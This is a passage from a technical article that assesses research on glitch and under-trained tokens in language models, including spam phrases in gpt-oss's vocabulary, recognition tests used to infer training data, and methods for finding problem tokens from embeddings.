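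Finke suggests that the five-byte sequence mixes two text encodings and spells "border gate" in Chinese. A simpler explanation is that it is a fragment of "澳门", the Chinese name for Macau. That name takes six bytes in UTF-8, and the token consists of the last five.

The long tail holds very different kinds of token:

| Group | Examples, with norms |
|---|---|
| English | " accordingly" (246.7), " code" (243.7), "The" (233.2), "Moreover" (229.0), " logic" (212.3) |
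| Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus | "гылара" (213.8), "еиԥшым" (207.8), " акоронавирус" ("coronavirus", 198.9) |
| Chinese | "这里只有精品" ("only fine things here", 212.4), "天天好彩票" ("good lottery every day", 206.6) |

The English tokens are either very common or typical of reasoning and code. One of them, "ocode" (235.1), is in use rather than a leftover piece, because the tokenizer splits " pseudocode" into " pseud" and "ocode". The Abkhaz word for coronavirus suggests that some of the tokenizer's training text dates from 2020 or later.

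Spam phrases are prominent among the Chinese tokens partly because the vocabulary contains many of them. Soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, published a list of its 100 longest Chinese tokens. Zeyi Yang reported in MIT Technology Review (*GPT-4o’s Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites*) that only three were phrases from everyday conversation.

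In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a panel of experts label every token with more than two Chinese characters. The panel classed 773 of them, or 46.6 per cent, as "polluted", including 459 about gambling and 219 with adult content. It found no polluted tokens in the older GPT-4 vocabulary. The combined share of gambling and adult content among the long Chinese tokens is given as more than 40 per cent in the preprint but more than 23 per cent in the conference abstract. By either count, a random sample of long Chinese tokens from this vocabulary would contain plenty of spam.

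Finke reports that tokens with high norms are always far from the mean embedding, whereas the odd strings in GPT-J are close to it. But this compares different kinds of token. The tokens nearest GPT-J's centroid include the bytes that UTF-8 never uses, and in gpt-oss those bytes are mostly in the short group.

Each of the short embeddings is within about 2 of the origin, so they must all be at nearly the same distance from the gpt-oss centroid. Whether they are near the centroid or far from it depends on how far the centroid is from the origin. Finke's published tables give only norms, but the accompanying repository has a script, embedding_distances_to_mean.py, that calculates the distances. Its output for the unused bytes would show whether gpt-oss reverses the GPT-J pattern.

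### Did the model receive the spam phrases?

Finke asks why the spam phrases have such high norms. The model probably received them during training, because weight decay should otherwise have shrunk their embeddings like those of the reserved entries.

The argument depends on gpt-oss having untied embeddings, which one reader of the analysis questioned. In the model card, OpenAI lists 1.16 billion embedding parameters, about twice the vocabulary size times the embedding width (201,088 × 2,880), so the input and output embeddings are separate matrices. An unused token's input embedding therefore either keeps its starting value or shrinks, so an unused spam phrase should be in the short group with the unused bytes.

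The norms above 200 must come from the input matrix, because the output matrix's rows are too short. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) reports that the largest singular value of gpt-oss-120b's output matrix is 21.76. A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any vector, so none of its rows can be longer than that.

A spam phrase with an input norm of 207 therefore almost certainly appeared in training text. It may have appeared only a few times, since Adam enlarges the updates to rare tokens. OpenAI could also have copied the embeddings from an earlier model with the same vocabulary, so the phrase may have been in that model's training text instead.

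Finke offers two guesses about why these English tokens have embeddings with high norms. The last stage of training may have been practice on coding tasks, during which weight decay slightly shrank the embeddings of tokens that those tasks didn't use. Alternatively, words used in reasoning may get especially large updates. Neither guess explains why lottery phrases, which aren't useful for coding or reasoning, have norms almost as high.

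Readers also disputed whether OpenAI applied weight decay to the embeddings. Many developers don't, and the model card's section on pretraining doesn't mention weight decay. The short group would be untrained either way, but the dispute matters for another of Finke's suggestions, estimating the number of training steps from the group's average norm.

This works only if the starting values are known. PyTorch, the software OpenAI used, starts embeddings with a standard deviation of 1 by default, which gives a norm of about 54 in 2,880 dimensions. With the earlier example's weight decay multiplier of 0.99997 per step, the norm would fall to 2 after about 110,000 steps. But starting values with a standard deviation of 0.037 would give a norm of 2 without any weight decay. The spread of the norms doesn't help distinguish these cases, because weight decay shrinks the spread and the average by the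 same factor.

### Long input embeddings and short output embeddings

The results differ for the output matrix. Miyashita scored each token by summing the absolute values of its coordinates along the matrix's singular directions, which is another way to measure the length of its row. The average score was 9.95. Reserved entries scored lowest, at about 0.63, and a dense group of Chinese lottery phrases scored nearly as low, at about 0.87.

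These phrases are of the same kind as those in Finke's list, though not necessarily the same tokens. If they overlap, some spam phrases have long input embeddings and very short output embeddings in gpt-oss, possibly because the model received them as input but seldom had to predict them. In chat training, for example, developers often train a model to predict only its own replies, so a phrase in a user's message affects the phrase's input embedding, but the model isn't trained to predict it.

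That explanation is speculative, because in ordinary pretraining almost every token is both an input and a prediction target. But it would fit one of Finke's examples. When GPT-5 was asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", a single token, it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". GPT-5 seems to have learned roughly what the token meant without learning to produce it.

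### The recognition test

To find out which tokens the models had learned, Finke took the 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms and asked five OpenAI models to translate each into English and name its language. Each model had four attempts per token. As a control, Finke gave the phrases to Claude 4, an Anthropic model with a different vocabulary. It always answered correctly, so the phrases are easy enough for a model that can read them in smaller pieces.

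The table counts the 49 results in Finke's published list:

| Model | Four correct | Two or three | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 | 6 | 7 | 32 |
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 10 | 3 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 13 | 6 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 6 | 7 | 26 |

All five models recognised two of the tokens every time: the name of a Chinese website for military enthusiasts and a phrase for a category of adult film. Eleven other tokens were never recognised by any of the models.

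A larger test gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI models to explain the polluted tokens and to repeat them. The nine models that share GPT-4o's vocabulary explained between 29 and 48 per cent of the tokens and repeated between 33 and 60 per cent. For normal Chinese tokens, they scored at least 81 per cent on both tasks. GPT-4-turbo, which uses the older vocabulary and splits the same phrases into smaller tokens, repeated all of them.

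### From recognition to training data

Finke infers from a model's correct translation of a token that the token was in the training data. A person can work out the meaning of an unfamiliar phrase from its characters, but a model that receives the phrase as one token has only an embedding, which started as random numbers. If the model can translate the token, it must have learned the meaning from text in which the token occurred.

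This kind of conclusion, that a particular text was in a model's training data, is called membership inference. It is normally very difficult with large commercial models, so a method that needs only a few prompts would be valuable.

The inference fails if the phrase doesn't reach the model as a single token. A space or punctuation mark next to the phrase can change how the tokenizer splits it, and the model could then translate it from ordinary tokens, as Claude presumably does. Anyone repeating the test can check for this by running each prompt through the tokenizer first.

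It is harder to rule out that the model only partly knows what the phrases mean. Finke found that the long embeddings are more similar in direction than average, and a large share of the phrases concern lotteries. A model that had learned only that a token looks like Chinese gambling spam could sometimes guess an acceptable translation. But it would need some training on the token to know even that, so this objection weakens the claim that the model understands the phrase more than the claim that it saw the phrase in training.

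The scoring is also uncertain. One reader complained that many of the translations in Finke's table miss the meaning. For example, the table translates "律宾" as "Law Bin", but these are the last two characters of the Chinese name for the Philippines. GPT-5 scored four out of four on this fragment, though it isn't obvious how to translate it correctly.

Four attempts per token are also too few to give a precise score. For example, a phrase for a gambling app's invitation code appears twice in the list, perhaps because one version begins with a space. GPT-5 was right two or three times for one entry and never for the other.

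Finke concludes that tokens the models failed to recognise were probably not in the training data. This reverse inference is weaker because the norms suggest otherwise. No model ever recognised "彩娱乐彩票", a phrase about lottery entertainment, yet its norm is 207.7, about a hundred times that of the unused bytes. The 120b model was probably trained on this token without learning enough to translate it. We can't check this for GPT-5 because OpenAI hasn't published its embeddings.

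Some failures may also be due more to the phrases themselves than to training. Four of the 11 tokens that no model recognised are awkward fragments, such as one that Finke translates as "Daily Lottery Winner Can". In Zhang and colleagues' test, even GPT-4-turbo explained only 72 per cent of the polluted phrases, compared with 86 per cent of normal ones.

General weakness in Chinese is a less likely cause. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b scored up to 83.6 per cent in Chinese on a translated exam covering many subjects. *OpenAI's gpt-oss is already old news* quotes a commentator who describes gpt-oss as trained mainly on English and reportedly terrible at writing German. That description is a better reason not to assume that gpt-oss and GPT-5 learned from the same mix of text than it is to suspect weak Chinese. Direct tests on GPT-5 are therefore more informative about GPT-5 than the norms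 in gpt-oss.

### Where the phrases came from

Even a successful membership inference doesn't identify the source. Finke noticed that recognised phrases tended to have more search hits on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The rank correlation between the number of hits and the number of correct answers was 0.448, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Some of the GitHub pages were spam, and others listed phrases for content filters to block.

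The correlation is moderate and doesn't show that OpenAI used GitHub as a source, because a phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common elsewhere too, as Finke acknowledges. A better test would also count the phrases in a general web crawl. If GitHub hits still predicted recognition among phrases that were equally common on the web, the evidence that OpenAI used GitHub would be stronger.

Finke also concludes that GPT-5 "was trained on phrases from adult websites". Some readers found this misleading, because the test shows only that the model learned phrases that also occur on such websites. It could have learned them from a block list, which contains the same phrases in order to filter them out.

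Ordinary websites can contain them too. Fanatical Futurist (2024) describes how spammers hijack unrelated web pages. Zhang and colleagues found an example in mC4, a public collection of web text. The page was a normal Chinese news article with gambling spam at the top and bottom, and one GPT-4o token, the name of a lottery game, appeared 67 times. A developer who removed every gambling and adult site from the data could still have kept this page.

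### How much spam was there?

Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate the amount of spam from token IDs, since BPE tends to give more frequent strings lower IDs. They used public text collections to estimate how ID usually relates to frequency, then tested the method on mC4. They estimated that 3.13 per cent of the Chinese text was polluted, while their manual check gave 2.14 per cent.

They then applied the method to a GPT-4o token, the name of a Japanese adult-film actress, and estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5 per cent of the model's Chinese training data. As a check, they mixed such pages into the Pile at that rate and built a new vocabulary. The name became token 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o's vocabulary, 185,946.

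This check supports the estimate only for the text used to build the vocabulary. Token numbers are fixed before the model's training begins, so they contain no information about what OpenAI removed afterwards. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify the figure without OpenAI's data.

They also state that the name appeared about 2.6 times as often as "您好", a polite "hello". This ratio seems to compare amounts of text instead of occurrences, because the formula multiplies each token's frequency by its length in bytes, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two. The greeting's token number is 188,633, only 1.4 per cent higher than the name's, so their estimated counts should be almost equal.

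Researchers still disagree about how much of this spam reached the models. Cai told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI may not have cleaned the Chinese text properly before building the vocabulary. If OpenAI cleaned it later, before training the models, most of the spam tokens would have become rare. Zhang and colleagues instead suppose that the spam was widespread in pretraining and missing only from the later stages. The long input embeddings in gpt-oss suggest that OpenAI did not remove all the spam, but they are compatible with both accounts because a few occurrences may be enough to produce them. The short output embeddings that Miyashita found for lottery phrases fit Cai's account somewhat better, since they suggest that gpt-oss seldom had to predict those phrases.

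## When does the distance ranking fail?

The distance ranking fails when the analyst searches the wrong end of it, when harmless tokens rank at the extremes, and when problem tokens lie at ordinary distances from the centroid. It also misleads if the analyst measures one model and draws conclusions about another. Even a good ranking shows only where tokens lie, not how they behave, and some tokens misbehave in some prompts but not others.

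### The wrong end

Searching only the far end of the ranking would miss GPT-J's main cluster of problem tokens, and searching only the near end would miss GPT-2 XL's.

GPT-2 small has suspicious tokens at both ends of the distance ranking, so searching only one end would miss some. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) also found that many of the longest embeddings in GPT-2 belong to rare tokens, including known glitch tokens. The longer a token's embedding, the more it tends to point against a constant vector that the model adds to every final hidden state. This lowers the token's logit in any context, as expected under Land and Bartolo's hypothesis about unused tokens.

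### Harmless tokens at the extremes

The tokens farthest from a model's centroid can be ordinary words. An unsigned data sheet, *OpenLLaMa-3b*, ranks the 32,000 tokens of an open reproduction of Meta's Llama. The ten farthest are "Braves", "HMS", "Lama", "Putin", "Ethiopia", "jewellery", "IQ", "Omaha", "wallpaper" and "Orthodox". "Braves" is 2.10 from the centroid, more than nine standard deviations above the average distance of 1.25. The sheet doesn't report whether the model can repeat these words, but nothing about them suggests a problem.

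The ten tokens nearest the centroid are single characters, such as "O", "Z", "s" and "!". Their index numbers suggest that they are untrained, although they too look like false alarms. Each index is the character's byte value plus 3 (the letter "O" is byte 79 and token 82), which is how Llama-style vocabularies number their spare byte tokens. Land and Bartolo found that many of these byte tokens are redundant, because each common character also has a normal token and the tokenizer always uses that one.

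Their distances fit this explanation. All ten are about 0.185 from the centroid. The centroid is 0.1847 from the origin, so embeddings that had shrunk almost to zero would be about that far from it. The ranking has therefore probably found untrained tokens, but they are harmless because no text can produce them.

The tokens for the 13 bytes that UTF-8 never uses are also untrained but harmless. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured the embedding norms of four recent open models, two of them from the Qwen family. In each model, exactly these 13 of the 128 non-ASCII byte tokens had norms far below the rest.

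As in OLMo-1B, very common tokens can also look rarer than they are. In Qwen3.5-9B, the typical input embedding norm rose with frequency to 0.96 for tokens that appear about once every 180,000 tokens of text. It then fell to 0.79 for those that appear about once every 560, below the median of 0.89 for ordinary tokens. The norm peaked at a higher frequency in Qwen3.8-27B, which has the same vocabulary, so the vocabulary can't determine where the peak falls. The fourth model, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, had no such peak.

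Zhang and colleagues estimated token frequencies from the norms and compared them with counts from public text. For byte tokens that occur in text, the estimate for Qwen3.8-27B was too low by a factor of 4. For Qwen3.5-9B and the small model MiniCPM5-2B, where these tokens are past the turning point, it was too low by a factor of 50 to 60.

These results are about norms, and distances from the centroid could behave differently. But Zhang and colleagues suggest that training pulls the most frequent tokens towards the average direction, which would also help explain why GPT-2 XL's most common words are closest to its centroid.

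A token's distance from the centroid may depend on how it is used as well as how often. Several of GPT-J's farthest tokens, such as "gif", "kids" and "journal", have no leading space, so the tokenizer rarely uses them for ordinary words in a sentence. They probably occur mostly in file names, web addresses and code. Such a token could appear often in the training data and still have an unusual embedding.

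### Problem tokens at ordinary distances

The token " petertodd" was among the strangest in GPT-3. When investigators prompted the model with it, GPT-3 often wrote about " Leilan" instead, and its stories were full of gods. But " petertodd" is the 74th nearest token to GPT-J's centroid, so a list of the 50 nearest would leave it out. In both GPT-2 models it is at about the average distance, so a search of the tokens nearest to and farthest from the centroid would not find it.

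The token " gmaxwell", which failed in less dramatic ways, is also at an unremarkable distance from the centroid in GPT-2 small (3.26, compared with an average of 3.39). Many of the 133 tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins considered truly anomalous cluster at one end of the ranking, but some appear at every distance.

The ranking may still be right about GPT-2. GPT-2 could have seen " petertodd" often enough to learn it normally, in which case the token's embedding should be at an ordinary distance from the centroid. It would then be a mistake to expect GPT-2's embeddings to reveal a fault in GPT-3.

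A ranking can also show too little early in training. Lopardo and colleagues plotted the embeddings of the untied OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps, or 20 billion tokens. The norms in the input matrix were still clustered between about 0.8 and 1.0, close to their starting values, while the output matrix had changed substantially. At that stage, rare and common tokens are hard to tell apart by the norms of their input embeddings.

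Someone can also hide a token on purpose. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of moving tokens between models, shows that deliberately constructed embeddings can pass geometric checks.

### How many problem tokens are there to miss?

The number of misses depends on what counts as a problem token. Rumbelow and Watkins judged only 133 of their 374 suspicious tokens "truly weird", by a definition they call "somewhat fuzzy". ChatGPT or davinci-instruct-beta could readily reproduce each of the other 241, but they couldn't both do so easily when the token stood alone.

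The boundary is uncertain. For example, the token " Leilan" is on the list of 241 merely confused tokens, even though GPT-3 repeatedly produced it in response to " petertodd".

How well the ranking seems to work depends heavily on which list of tokens it is tested against. The 50 tokens nearest GPT-J's centroid include roughly a quarter of the list of about 140 candidates, but only a tenth of all 374 suspicious tokens. Both figures are only a rough guide because they compare positions in GPT-J with behaviour in GPT-3.

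The more tokens a test counts as faulty, the smaller the share of them a short list can include. In Llama 3.1 8B, 22,026 tokens failed Tang and colleagues' tests. An analyst who inspected the 100 tokens nearest the centroid and the 100 farthest from it could find fewer than 1 per cent of these, even if all 200 were faulty. Land and Bartolo's stricter test confirmed 556 tokens in the earlier Llama 3 8B, and a list of 200 could include at most 36 per cent of those.

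Many of the failures in the broader test may have little to do with the token's own embedding. Tang and colleagues removed the merges that create the failing tokens, so the models received shorter pieces instead. Llama 3.1 8B then passed all three tasks for only 37 per cent of the tokens that had failed, and Qwen3.8-27B for 41 per cent. In the remaining cases, the model still failed at least one task even though it no longer received the suspect token.

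This doesn't rule out a fault in the original embeddings, because the shorter pieces can have problems of their own. Tang and colleagues fixed an average of 85 per cent of the failures across ten models by searching for the best way to split each token. Splitting may also make it easier to spell a token and count its letters, even if its embedding isn't faulty.

### Measuring one model to learn about another

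Researchers didn't have access to GPT-3's embeddings, so they looked for outliers in GPT-2 and GPT-J and then tried those tokens on GPT-3. This finds candidates but can't show where the tokens lie in GPT-3's embedding space.

Rumbelow and Watkins wondered whether the token " newcom" has a special position among GPT-3's embeddings, but they could not check. They had asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat 133 anomalous tokens, using 12 versions of the request, and estimated that about 15 per cent of the thousands of answers contained " newcom". GPT-3 has no trouble repeating " newcom" itself. GPT-2 and GPT-J didn't produce " newcom" in this way, so their embeddings were unlikely to explain the behaviour.

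Models that share a vocabulary can have different problem tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a problem token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. The difference can be large even within one family. The first Gemma models came in two sizes with the same vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Land and Bartolo tested 5,117 tokens in each and confirmed 3,161 in the 2-billion-parameter version but only 800 in the 7-billion-parameter version. A list taken from the smaller model would therefore give a poor estimate of how many tokens fail in the larger one.

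A list of candidates from one model is still useful for another with the same vocabulary. Land and Bartolo took candidates from open models that use the GPT-4 vocabulary and tried them on OpenAI's models. Every model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. Sometimes a model produced a different string and then failed to distinguish it from the original.

EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* prompted GPT-3 models with tokens that lie near the centroid in other models. The strange responses were correlated between a base model and the instruction-following models built from it, which made it possible to work out which base model several of them came from. This suggests that the details of the misbehaviour come from each model's own pretraining, so another model's embeddings can't reveal them.

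### Does being near the centroid make a token fail?

Rumbelow and Watkins tested whether GPT-2 and GPT-J could repeat the anomalous tokens. These models had not learned to follow instructions and almost never repeated the tokens when asked directly, so Rumbelow and Watkins used a three-shot prompt, which gives three examples of the task before the real question. The examples used the strings "Turntable", " expectation" and "215", each followed by an arrow and the same string again. The fourth line gave an anomalous token and an arrow, and the model had to continue the line.

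The table shows how often each model repeated the string correctly. The nonsense strings were random combinations of letters and digits.

| Model | Where the anomalous tokens tend to be | Anomalous tokens | Ordinary words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Near the centroid | 18 of 85 (21 per cent) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | Far from the centroid | 43 of 85 (51 per cent) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
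| GPT-J | Near the centroid | 17 of 85 (20 per cent) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The model can repeat the unfamiliar nonsense strings because the tokenizer splits them into short, familiar tokens, which the model copies one by one. An anomalous token is also a strange string, but the model receives it as a single embedding.

GPT-2 XL did much better than the other two models on the anomalous tokens, and it is the only one in which those tokens tend to be far from the centroid. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that being near the centroid might make a token harder to repeat. The Interior Conjecture offers one possible reason, though it concerns only output embeddings.

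Three models are too few to establish that position affects the score. If it had no effect and each model was equally likely to come first, GPT-2 XL would still have had the best score one time in three. The uncertainty comes from the number of models, so testing more tokens wouldn't help.

The models also differ in other ways that could explain the scores. GPT-2 XL is about 12 times as large as GPT-2 small and was also better at repeating ordinary words. GPT-J is larger still, but it was trained on different text, and Land and Bartolo's results suggest that more of GPT-2's vocabulary was under-trained in GPT-J. One reader pointed out that GPT-J is the only one of the three with untied embeddings, which may make rare tokens harder to repeat. In a tied model, the same vector represents a token in the prompt and scores it as an answer, so the model may be able to copy a token it has hardly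 ever seen.

The choice of tokens may also have affected the comparison. The list of anomalous tokens began with ones close to the centroid in GPT-2 small and GPT-J, so the 85 test tokens may include more that were badly trained in those two models than in GPT-2 XL.

GPT-J may also have difficulty repeating the tokens nearest its centroid because they are so close to each other. It receives almost the same vector for each of them, so it has little information about which one to repeat. If this is the cause, a tight cluster far from the centroid would be just as difficult, and the centroid is merely where GPT-J's cluster happens to be.

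Rarity could also explain why tokens near the centroid are hard to repeat. *glitch token catalog almost a full clear*, the post that the OpenWebText counts come from, reports that most of the rare tokens its author tested behaved as glitch tokens. If rare tokens are both close to the centroid and hard to repeat, those two properties will be correlated even if neither causes the other.

A better test would compare pairs of tokens from a single model that were equally frequent in training but lie at different distances from the centroid. An experimenter could also move an embedding and leave the rest of the model unchanged. *Nokens* proposes something similar, using random points in the embedding space to imitate glitch tokens, but this is only a proposal.

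Position does affect how a model interprets an embedding, as GPT-J's definitions of artificial embeddings showed. In a similar experiment described in OpenLLaMA's data sheet, the model defined 22 of 50 artificial embeddings at a distance of 0.25 as "a person who is a member of a group or organization". It gave the same definition when the prompt contained nothing between the quotation marks. An embedding close to OpenLLaMA's centroid is also close to zero, so the model may be treating it as an almost empty input. But both experiments tested definitions, and a model might fail to define a token that it can still repeat.

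### Cases that positions can't settle

Some tokens never reach the model because the tokenizer doesn't produce them, even from their own text. Land and Bartolo call these tokens unreachable and find them by converting each token to text and tokenizing the result, which requires no embeddings. In Cohere's Command R models, more than 1,400 emoji tokens that the developers had added by hand were unreachable, and all of them looked untrained. A distance ranking could flag every one, even though typing the emoji would never produce those tokens.

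An unreachable token can also have an embedding that looks well trained. The tokenizer of the OLMo models has over 200 unreachable tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks, and many of them occurred in the training data. Land and Bartolo traced this partly to a change in the tokenizer software. The embeddings reflect how the old version split text, so finding which tokens are unreachable today requires testing the current tokenizer.

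Other tokens appear only in the input. AI21's Jamba model has a marker for the start of a text. The marker's embedding shows clear signs of training, but when prompts called for repeating the marker, the model never gave it a probability above about one in 100 million. The marker therefore fails the repetition test, but the model may be handling it correctly, since the marker never needs to appear in the output.

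A third difficulty is that the same token can fail in one prompt and work in another. Land and Bartolo note that their repetitive prompts make a token easy to reproduce, so a token that passes can still cause errors in other prompts. A model may also fail for reasons unrelated to its training on the token. For example, a bias toward English may lead it to translate a foreign word instead of copying it.

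Many of the anomalous tokens led GPT-3 to give varying answers to the same prompt, even though Rumbelow and Watkins always had it choose the most probable next token, which should produce the same answer every time. They seldom repeated a prompt more than 15 times and expected that there was more to find. A token's embedding has a single position, so its distance from the centroid can't explain why the answer changes.

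### A search without embeddings

*Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes a January 2025 search of DeepSeek-V3 that found many glitch tokens without using embeddings. The search started with the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and excluded those with non-standard characters, which left 70,698. The model was then asked to repeat each one in two slightly different prompts. A program saved the failures, and trivial ones, such as extra spaces and refusals to repeat slurs, were removed by hand.

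Many of the remaining tokens were fragments. The model expanded "CHANTABILITY" to "MERCHANTABILITY", for instance, much as ChatGPT had turned "ignty" into "sovereignty". One of the stranger tokens was " Nameeee", which the model treated as various symbols and emoji. In a question about "John Nameeee", it treated the name as John McCain or John the Baptist. Perhaps a hundred failing tokens came from other languages, mostly Cebuano and others from the Philippines.

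The token "Espesye" shows why a single test isn't enough. DeepSeek-V3 could usually produce it but sometimes behaved as if it couldn't, and the author couldn't reproduce the model's oddest response.

The results also differed between V3 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3. The special tokens that mark where R1's reasoning begins and ends behaved normally in V3 but disrupted R1, which sometimes stopped reasoning when a prompt contained the end marker. Because R1 uses that marker to end its reasoning, the disruption may result from training on the token rather than from a lack of training.

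The search could also miss anomalous tokens because both prompts put the token in quotation marks. One reader showed that this can change how the tokenizer splits the text. The string "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT" is normally one token, but after a quotation mark it becomes several, so the prompts never tested the token itself. When the reader entered the string without quotation marks, the model identified it as a "^" symbol.

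The filter also left about 57,000 tokens untested, including nearly all the Chinese ones. Another reader pointed out that the tokenizer's decoder would have turned most of these into normal text. The author had not yet looked at the embeddings, so the search doesn't show how many of the tokens it found are outliers.

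## Which methods find problem tokens more reliably?

Land and Bartolo developed the best-tested method for finding problem tokens from a model's embeddings. They measure how close each token is to tokens that are almost certainly untrained, then prompt the model with the closest ones. Newer tools use other signals and find more failing tokens in some models, but their developers define failure differently, so the published scores are rarely comparable.

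### A better reference point

The centroid is a poor reference point because untrained tokens can be near it or far from it. Land and Bartolo replace it with *r*, the average output embedding of tokens that are almost certainly untrained, such as padding rows or placeholders like "unused_token123". For models with tied embeddings, they score each token by the cosine distance between its output embedding and *r*. A low score is suspicious because training pushes untrained tokens in a common direction. For untied models, they use the norm of the input embedding, which requires no reference tokens. A low norm is suspicious because unused input embeddings stay small or shrink.

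Measuring distance from *r* should put untrained tokens at the same end of the ranking in every model. In the five-token toy vocabularies, the untrained token was farthest from the centroid in the first arrangement and nearest in the other two, but in all three it would be right next to any other untrained token.

Measuring Euclidean distance from unused tokens can still miss a token that had a little unusual training. The token "soDeliveryDate", which behaved oddly in GPT-3 models, is 5.41 from the centroid of GPT-2 small, while the unused bytes on the published list are about 1.53 from it. "soDeliveryDate" is therefore at least 3.88 from those bytes. A typical token is about 3.72 from them (the square root of 3.39² + 1.53²), so "soDeliveryDate" would look well trained by this measure.

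Miyashita's score adds up the absolute values of a token's output embedding coordinates along the singular directions of the output embedding matrix. It requires no reference tokens or prompts. Tokens that score more than two standard deviations below the average are candidate problem tokens.

In gpt-oss-120b, this gave 9,819 candidates, or 4.9 per cent of the vocabulary. They include "植物百科通", which Chinese and Japanese users had already reported as faulty. In the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, some of the lowest-scoring tokens were Thai words for "that", "have" and "all". These words are common in Thai, though the model may have been trained on little Thai text.

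Miyashita has not tested the score against a list of known glitch tokens. The score also depends on where the origin is, so adding the same vector to every output embedding would change the scores but not the model's predictions. The Euclidean distance between a token's embedding and *r* avoids this problem because both would move by the same amount.

### Prompting the candidates

A token with an unusual score is only a candidate problem token, so Land and Bartolo test each token in the most suspicious 2 per cent of the vocabulary with three repetitive prompts. They leave out incomplete byte sequences and tokens that the tokenizer never produces, because neither can appear in an ordinary prompt.

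- The first describes a device that repeats its input exactly, and gives nearly 20 examples in which it has already repeated the candidate.
- The second asks what the candidate means, after an example in which an assistant begins its answer by quoting the unfamiliar string.
- The third is a text that repeats the candidate over and over.

The model generates three tokens after each prompt, which gives it nine chances to produce the candidate. Land and Bartolo count the candidate as confirmed if its probability stays below 1 per cent in all nine positions. This standard is demanding because the prompts make a normal token very easy to predict. A token with a probability of 2 per cent in just one position would not be confirmed, even though the model would hardly ever produce it.

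In OLMo v1.7, testing nearly the whole vocabulary confirmed 191 problem tokens. The shortlist of 993 tokens contained 175 of them, or 92 per cent (the main results table gives 178 instead of 175). A random selection of 993 tokens would have contained about four.

OLMo's developers also gave Land and Bartolo counts of how often each token occurred in the first pass through the training data. All the scores correlated strongly with these counts across ten orders of magnitude, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. The scores therefore measure how much training a token had, not just whether it was trained.

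This is the strongest evidence for any of the methods, but it comes from one model, OLMo v1.7. That model is also a favourable case, because weight decay had shrunk its untrained input embeddings almost to zero.

Land and Bartolo also acknowledge that someone has to choose the reference tokens by hand for tied models, and that the input norm depends on starting values and weight decay. They tested only models that use BPE, and they note that the results could differ for Unigram, which builds a vocabulary without leaving unused fragments behind.

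### Does subtracting the centroid help?

Subtracting the centroid before calculating the cosine distances does not consistently help. Land and Bartolo tried it because the embeddings in Gemma models are all very similar, which could hide the differences between trained and untrained tokens. They subtracted the centroid from every output embedding, recalculated *r*, and tested the top 2 per cent again.

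The table shows how many of the candidates selected by each score were confirmed as problem tokens. Each score selected the same number of candidates from a given model, so a higher number is better.

| Model | Cosine distance from *r* | The same, after subtracting the centroid | Euclidean distance from *r* | Norm of input embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 3,161 | 3,310 | 3,052 | – |
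| Gemma 7B | 800 | 802 | 800 | – |
| Command R | 306 | 302 | 309 | – |
| Command R+ | 75 | 79 | 83 | – |
| GPT-2 Medium | 49 | 49 | 49 | – |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 63 | 54 | 60 | 53 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 177 | 178 | 179 | 175 |

Subtracting the centroid raised the number of problem tokens found by 5 per cent in Gemma 2B and lowered it by 14 per cent in Mistral. In the other models, the number changed by at most four. Land and Bartolo also tried removing the direction in which the embeddings vary most, but this gave no consistent gain either. In Mistral, the input norm, which they recommend for untied models, found the fewest problem tokens.

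None of these scores ranks tokens by their distance from the centroid. Even after the subtraction, they still compare each token with untrained tokens, so the table can't show how many problem tokens the centroid ranking would find.

A baseline in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* comes closer to testing the centroid method. The researchers used k-means to divide each of eight models' vocabularies into 50 clusters, then treated the tokens in the cluster nearest the centre of the embedding space as the problem tokens. On average, 30.1 per cent of the tokens in this cluster failed the researchers' tests, compared with 3.2 per cent of randomly selected tokens. Tokens near the centre were therefore more likely to fail, but the cluster contained only 24.4 per cent of all the failing tokens.

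In GPT-2 XL, the central cluster held 41 per cent of the failing tokens, although Rumbelow and Watkins found the anomalous tokens farthest from that model's centroid. The researchers who reported the cluster don't specify how they calculated the centre, so it may not be the centroid.

### Clusters, internal activity and uncertainty

The same researchers developed GlitchHunter, which looks for groups of problem tokens anywhere in the embedding space. It first builds a graph that links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer tokens. The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into densely linked groups. GlitchHunter prompts the model with 5 per cent of the tokens in each group and discards the groups in which none of the sampled tokens fails. It then builds a new graph from the remaining tokens and repeats the process until there are no more groups to discard.

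In the researchers' tests on eight models, 99.4 per cent of the tokens GlitchHunter selected were faulty (its precision), and it found 63.2 per cent of all the faulty tokens (its recall). It took 41 to 124 minutes per model, while testing every token took 237 to 644 minutes. The published algorithm appears to contain a mistake that matters for anyone reimplementing it. It keeps a group if the share of failures is at least a set threshold, but the researchers set that threshold to zero, which would keep every group.

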